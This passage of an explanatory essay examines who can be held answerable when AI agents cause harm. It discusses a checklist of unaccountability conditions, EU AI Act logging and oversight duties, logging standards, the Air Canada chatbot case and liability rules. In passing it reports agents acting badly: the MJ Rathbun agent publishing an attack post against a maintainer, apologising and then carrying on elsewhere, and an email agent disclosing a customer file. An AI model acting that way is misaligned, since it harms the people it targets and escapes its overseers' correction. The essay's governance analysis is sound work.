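The last step of that argument doesn't follow. An AI that can't bear responsibility doesn't take any away from people, but there may have been no responsible person in the first place. When lightning burns down a house, the fact that lightning can't be responsible doesn't make the owner or the builder responsible. The argument needs another reason to think that someone must be responsible for every harm an agent causes. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus that any proposed solution has closed the moral gap.

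Much of this dispute can stay unsettled when deciding who is answerable, because a party can be answerable for something without deserving blame. One expert whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared an AI to a dog. If the dog bites somebody, the victim sues the owner. Even if the owner was careful and the dog had never bitten before, the victim still has somebody to turn to.

An institution can decide in advance who must answer for an agent. A firm could name a manager who must explain anything its email agent does, whether or not the manager could have foreseen it, and a regulator could require every firm to do so. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* proposes something similar. Before deployment, each party would have to document its obligations and the limits of its power to intervene, and the parties would have to rehearse their incident response with human participants.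 A rehearsal would test answerability fairly directly, because it would show whether the named manager picks up the phone, can get the log and has the authority to stop the agent.

This reply covers the agent that acted on its own and the skills that were harmful only in combination, but it has two weaknesses. A powerful company can use its contracts to assign the duty to somebody with less power, which creates another moral crumple zone. Assigning the duty also doesn't help when nobody can find the operator or the firm no longer exists.

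### Twenty questions about a system

Nguyen and colleagues have developed the most detailed method so far for identifying these situations. They use *constitutive unaccountability* to describe arrangements in which no suitable actor is available to answer.

The researchers searched for academic papers on unaccountable AI, narrowed down the 472 results, and followed citations to reach 15 papers for close analysis. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, seven had legal ones, and seven worked on the social side of the technology. This gave them 20 conditions in nine categories. Two came only from the interviews. One was that practitioners often have no contact with the standards that apply to them, and the other was the assumption that nobody can punish an AI.

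They turned each condition into a question, such as whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. They then tested the questions on OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's report and a security analysis, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

| Category, in plain terms | Conditions detected | One of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility spread over many parties | 4 of 4 | Hundreds of contributors and no designated owner |
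| An actor that nobody can sanction | 3 of 3 | The agent is only software on personal computers |
| Missing or unfamiliar rules | 2 of 2 | Unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers open-source agents |
| Behaviour that nobody can explain or trace | 2 of 2 | The agent ran without any registration |
| An actor without moral capacities | 1 of 1 | The agent apologised, then carried on elsewhere |
| Oversight that is too slow or goes out of date | 2 of 2 | The attack appeared before anyone could step in |
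| Blame shifted to someone else | 3 of 4 | The software's licence disclaims all liability |
| Claims that AI is beyond anyone's control | 0 of 1 | No evidence in the sources |
| Profit put before accountability | 0 of 1 | No ordinary commercial pressure |

Nguyen and colleagues also found eight links between categories. For example, when many companies contribute to a system, it becomes harder to understand, which makes it harder to oversee. They kept a link if at least three passages in the papers or interviews described it. The links therefore reflect what experts believe, and nobody has yet tested them against actual failures.

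They single out the agent's identity as new. Research on people who treat machines as human usually assumes those people know that the machine is artificial and who runs it. MJ Rathbun had a human-sounding name, a blog and accounts on several sites, and its operator was hidden. OpenClaw's standard personality file even includes the line "You're becoming someone." But Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI and had rejected the code partly for that reason. The problem was the hidden operator, and he would have been no better off if the same operator had called the agent "Bot 7."

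The questions are useful as a checklist. A firm that had gone through them before deploying its email agent would probably have noticed that its approver couldn't open attachments, or that nobody was responsible for the combination of two skills. The questions also cover what the ten auditability metrics leave out, such as licences that disclaim liability.

The questions have serious limits as a measure of answerability, though. They yield no score, and Nguyen and colleagues present them only as starting points for a closer look. Treating "17 of 20" as a score would be a mistake. Three of the questions ask whether the AI is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can learn from consequences. The answer would be "no" for any current AI system, including one whose owner has a named director ready to answer for everything it does. One serious condition, such as an operator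 nobody can find, can also matter more than ten mild ones.

The result depends on what is being assessed. Some answers for OpenClaw describe the open-source project and its hundreds of contributors, while others describe one anonymous person's use of it. A hospital that ran the same software with a named owner, an internal registry and a complaints office would get different answers to many of the questions. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one system and chose an unusually autonomous one. They haven't tested whether two assessors would agree about the same system.

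None of the questions covers who is entitled to demand an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues say they deliberately focused on the actor and left the forum for later work. A firm could therefore give reassuring answers to all the questions about its own structure while refusing to explain itself to anyone outside.

### Does effort really make no difference?

Nguyen and colleagues' appendix classes only three of the 20 conditions as outright impossible to resolve, which supports a much narrower claim than their statement that some arrangements defeat accountability "regardless of effort". All three are about the AI itself, which isn't a legal person, isn't a natural person and lacks moral capacities. A fourth condition, unclear regulation, is impossible to resolve only in places where no applicable law exists yet. They think existing measures can resolve three others, such as a manager having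 formal responsibility but no authority. The remaining 13 require new rules or incentives in at least some situations.

The three impossible conditions are reasons not to expect an AI to answer for itself, but they don't prevent a person or firm from answering for it. Nguyen and colleagues accept this, and say that governance can assign liability to humans regardless of fault, or keep agents out of settings where nobody could answer for them. They call this relocating or containing the problem, though it may be enough for the customer whose data leaked.

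Whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as effort. Nguyen and colleagues say that no effort *within* an unchanged arrangement can achieve accountability, and that the amount of change needed varies. The claim is close to true by definition if appointing a responsible manager or passing a law counts as changing the arrangement, but it is false for most of their conditions if those things count as effort.

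There are many more ways to make someone answerable before an agent runs than after it causes harm. Beforehand, a platform can require the agent's operator to register, a firm can agree to answer for combinations of skills, and a contract can give customers the right to an explanation. Even after harm, an unidentified operator may still be identifiable. Shambaugh found clues to the location of MJ Rathbun's operator but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt. GitHub and the model providers may also hold sign-in or payment records that a court could order them to produce. An operator who had given all of these companies false details would be much harder to reach, even if the agent's own log were improved.

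## What do laws and standards require, and whom do they hold liable?

From December 2027, European law will require logs for some AI agents, but it doesn't specify what most of those agents' logs must contain. Liability law is more developed. A Canadian tribunal and the California legislature have rejected the idea that a firm can avoid liability by blaming its AI, and under new EU product rules a company that withholds evidence risks losing its case. A victim may still get nothing if nobody can find the agent's operator or if the operator cannot pay.

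### Which agents must keep logs?

The EU's AI Act applies its main record-keeping duties only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness. They also include certain products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component in them. The firm's email agent is probably not high-risk. The credit check Osei requested might be, but only if the customer is an individual, because Annex III does not cover the creditworthiness of companies.

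The duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply to an agent put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

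Whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This could make many office agents high-risk, because providers often market them mainly on their breadth. The draft was published for comment in May 2026 and is not binding.

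Splitting a task between several agents probably won't avoid the rules either. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reads the draft to mean that complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole. A company can also take on a provider's duties by changing an agent's purpose. If it bought an office agent that was not high-risk and used it to assess individuals' creditworthiness, it would become responsible for the agent's logging capabilities.

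Some agents fall outside the Act almost entirely. The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or come under its bans or transparency rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. It also exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. MJ Rathbun's operator, who called the project a social experiment, might well qualify.

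### What the Act requires of logs and overseers

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of an agent that assesses creditworthiness must work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention tool arguments, delegation chains or refused actions.

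Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls. If the credit check relies on a rented model and an outside credit service, the Act may not require anyone to keep the logs held by the companies that supply them.

A firm that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would still have them when the customer complained after six weeks. But Anthropic took about seven months to identify its January incident, and by then such a firm could have deleted the evidence.

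Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who supervise the system to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and bring it to a safe stop. It doesn't require a human to approve every action. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the email agent were high-risk, giving its approver 30 seconds per email and no way to open attachments would be good evidence that the firm had failed in this duty. The approval log would not help the firm much, since it records only that someone clicked to approve each email.

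The July amendments also strengthen the EU's AI Office, whose remit includes AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying general-purpose model. The office can order a company to explain such a system and to keep any data needed for an assessment. This order can stop the company from deleting logs on schedule, but only once the office knows that something has gone wrong. The office can also question staff during an inspection, and a company that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover.

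### What standards add

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. Zhao and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on event logging for AI systems in general, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026, and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was under approval in late September. A European standard can have more legal weight, because once the EU formally recognises it, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

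The US standards agency, NIST, released the first public draft of AI 300-1 in July 2026. The draft has templates for documenting datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. An approval step belongs to the system around the model, so a vendor could complete every field without stating whether a human has to approve an agent's emails.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), written by an employee of a single company, proposes a much more detailed format for agents. Each entry has 11 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and a fingerprint of the previous entry. One possible outcome is "denied", so an agent that used this format would record the blocked first email. But the format has no field for the person the agent acts for and no action type for human approval. It has only an action type for passing a decision to a human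 and an optional note for when a human intervenes.

Sharif submitted the draft to the IETF in March 2026, and it was due to expire on 29 September. Its account of the AI Act is also unreliable. It treats the fields required for biometric systems as required for every high-risk system, and it wrongly attributes to Article 12 a duty to follow recognised standards. A firm that used the draft's compliance checklist could misunderstand its obligations.

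In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. They describe detailed operator logs that are protected against tampering, stored securely because they may contain sensitive data, and paired with alerts that help staff use them after an incident. They also cite OpenAI's proposal for a ledger of actions that users can read. With such a ledger, Osei might have noticed the request for a customer's full financial history the day it was made. But if the same harness wrote both the ledger and the operator's log, they would have the same gaps. The principles reflect expert opinion and company practice and are not binding.

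### Which record settles which claim?

Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them. The table lists four common claims from Zhao and colleagues and the evidence they think each one needs, alongside the nearest requirement in the texts above.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Nearest requirement or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Each run's record identifies the model, tool definitions and controls, and these match the versions in force | NIST's draft templates, which cover models and datasets but not controls |
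| "Every external action is logged" | The agent's log matches an independent record that every such action must reach | Article 12: the system must be able to record events |
| "A person approves every external message" | The authorization server holds a person's prior approval for each message and its details | Article 14: overseers must be able to intervene |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Another party holds a checkpoint, and an independent record shows whether entries are missing | Articles 19 and 26: keep the logs for at least six months |

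A firm could meet every requirement in the right-hand column without being able to prove any of the four claims. Contracts could fill some of these gaps. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer's auditor can obtain it. This works best for customers with bargaining power, and someone whose data the agent sends to a stranger may have no contract with the vendor.

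### Full logs and data protection

A log that is complete enough for an auditor may contain more personal data than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows. Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what an organisation needs for a stated purpose, and limits how long the organisation may keep it in a form that identifies people. It also requires organisations to be able to show that they follow these rules, which requires keeping records.

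A full log of the email run would contain customers' data. If it also showed which documents the approver had read and for how long, it would contain data about an employee's work. The AI Act doesn't resolve the conflict between keeping logs and protecting personal data. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, and firms must judge for themselves when it does.

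The solution in Sharif's draft is to ban raw inputs and outputs from the log and store only their fingerprints. An auditor could still match a fingerprint to a surviving file, but could not tell from the fingerprint alone whether a payment exceeded a limit. In the draft's example of a £500 transfer, the payment entry contains only a fingerprint of the details, and the amount appears in an optional field of an earlier entry.

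Fingerprints also protect privacy less than they seem to. If a fingerprint is made from a phone number alone, anyone who has it could find the number by computing the fingerprint of every possible number and looking for the match.

Sharif proposes that when someone asks for their data to be erased, the operator should replace the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's identifier and time, records the reason for the deletion, and stores the original entry's fingerprint so that the hash chain can still be checked. A firm could also replace an incriminating entry this way and cite the GDPR as its reason. An auditor would see that an entry had been deleted, but could not tell from the tombstone whether anyone had asked for the deletion. The GDPR rarely forces a firm to destroy evidence in a dispute, because the right to erasure has exceptions for data needed to meet a legal obligation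 or to bring or defend a legal claim.

A better approach may be to encrypt each entry's contents under its own key, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder does, and to chain together fingerprints of the encrypted data. Destroying one key would make that entry's contents unreadable without changing the chain. The firm could then keep the times, tools and approvals for years but the contents for only a few months. Some data protection authorities might not accept a destroyed key as erasure.

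### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered whether an airline was responsible for its chatbot's advice. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

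Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

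An auditor would have considered the evidence thin. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The screenshot was enough because the dispute concerned only what the chatbot had told him. A customer harmed by an agent's actions that they couldn't see would have no similar record to keep.

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts. It also rested on Air Canada's carelessness, so the airline might have won if it had shown that it tested the chatbot well and that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the error.

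### "The AI did it"

A California law, AB 316, bans a version of Air Canada's argument. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 prevents a defendant from blaming the agent, but it doesn't create a new right to compensation. A claimant still has to establish a ground for liability, such as negligence. A defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The publishers of two skills that were harmful only in combination could therefore both argue that they could not have foreseen the result. Defendants will need good records to argue convincingly that another party was at fault.

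### When a company withholds its logs

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to sue without access to the system's logs. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its licence.

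Articles 9 and 10 set out what happens when the company has the evidence:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The company must then disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, if the claimant asks for it. The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
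3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The company can try to rebut that presumption.

The presumption in the third step covers only the defect, so the claimant must still show that the defect caused the damage. The court can presume causation too, for example if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

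A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that cannot log its operation as the law requires. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a court could therefore presume that a high-risk agent without proper logging was defective. This seems to be the closest EU law comes to making a company pay for poor auditability.

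The words "at its disposal" may not cover a log that a company deleted on schedule before anybody complained, and it is unclear whether a court could treat the deletion as a failure to disclose. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is more explicit about lost electronic records. If a party should have kept records for a lawsuit but lost them through a lack of reasonable care, and nothing can replace them, the court can take steps to offset the harm to the other side. It can presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party *intended* to deprive the other side of them, so a firm that lost an authorization log in a careless storage migration would not face that presumption.

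The directive also covers a limited range of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they did not use for professional purposes. An agent that wiped somebody's private mail server could cause such damage. A business could not claim for money it lost through an agent's mistake. Nor could a customer claim just because an agent disclosed their file, since the directive does not cover breaches of privacy on their own. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers bear the main liability under the directive, so a firm that merely uses an agent is usually not liable under it.

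The GDPR is more useful for the disclosed customer file. Under Article 82, people can claim compensation from the organisation that decided how to use their data, unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation cannot escape liability just by showing that someone acting under its authority made a mistake. So the firm whose customer file was disclosed could not avoid liability just by blaming the employee who approved the email.

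### Proposals for developers

In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As of 4 December 2026, it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault against both makers and users of AI.

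Making developers liable would give victims a defendant who is usually easy to find and able to pay, even if the operator has disappeared. But it could be hard to show that an action was unintended. In MJ Rathbun's case, the best evidence would have been on the operator's machine, where a developer could not see it. A court would also have had to find out which of several companies' models had written the post.

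### Who can still avoid answering?

The table sets these rules against the five ways in which a perfectly logged system can leave nobody answerable.

| Situation | What the rules change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can name the operator | A distributor that doesn't identify its supplier within a month can be liable for a defective product | This helps to trace a product's maker, not the person running an agent |
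| Everyone kept to the rules | Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness, and the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the firm | Many purely financial losses still require proof of fault |
| The approver gets the blame | The firm has to answer to outsiders for its staff and software | The firm can still make the approver a scapegoat internally |
| Nobody has a right to ask | People can request their own data, courts can order disclosure, and the AI Office can demand explanations | Victims may never learn about the harm |
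| The chain ends at the agent | *Moffatt* and AB 316 reject the agent as a substitute defendant | The claimant may still have to prove negligence |

The rules help most in the last case and least in the first. None of them requires operators of ordinary agents to register, so a victim may have nobody to sue, no matter how strict the liability is.

Even when the liable operator is known, it may be unable to pay for the harm, and this can weaken its incentive to prevent it. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing €10 million of harm, and a €50,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is €100,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. But an operator with only €2 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is €20,000 and it saves money by going without the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the full €10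 million could insist on the safeguard or charge more without it. The Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but doesn't require them to.

### The case against strict liability

Under strict liability, a party pays for harm even if it was careful. This rule would cover cases where investigators can identify the error that caused the harm but find no breach of duty. Victims would also not have to prove how an agent's developers or operators fell short. The case for strict liability is strongest when a firm's agent affects people who never agreed to deal with it and cannot check its work.

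Strict liability for everything agents do could make some services less safe. Suppose a careful employee sends one letter in 10,000 to the wrong person, and an agent does so once in 50,000. If the firm pays for the employee's errors only when someone was negligent, but for every error the agent makes, it may be cheaper to keep the employee, who misdirects five times as many letters.

It could also put the cost on a party with little control. A model's developer often can't see which tools its customers connect or what permissions they give. If the developer had to pay for whatever MJ Rathbun did, the operator who told the agent to respond without asking would have less reason to supervise it. Developers might stop supplying small customers, or stop releasing models that anyone can download, because they could neither monitor the use nor charge for the risk. A court could reduce this problem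 by letting the developer recover its costs from a careless operator, but only if someone could find the operator.

Strict liability may weaken the incentive to keep good records. In a negligence case, a careful firm can defend itself with a detailed log that shows the precautions it took. Under strict liability, the firm is liable whether or not it took precautions, so the log helps it less, while the claimant can still use the log to prove what the agent did. A firm would still want records to recover money from a skill's publisher or a model's developer, but a firm with no such claim might prefer to keep as few as possible. Lawmakers who adopt strict liability for agents would therefore also need to require firms to keep specific records and set consequences for losing or withholding them.
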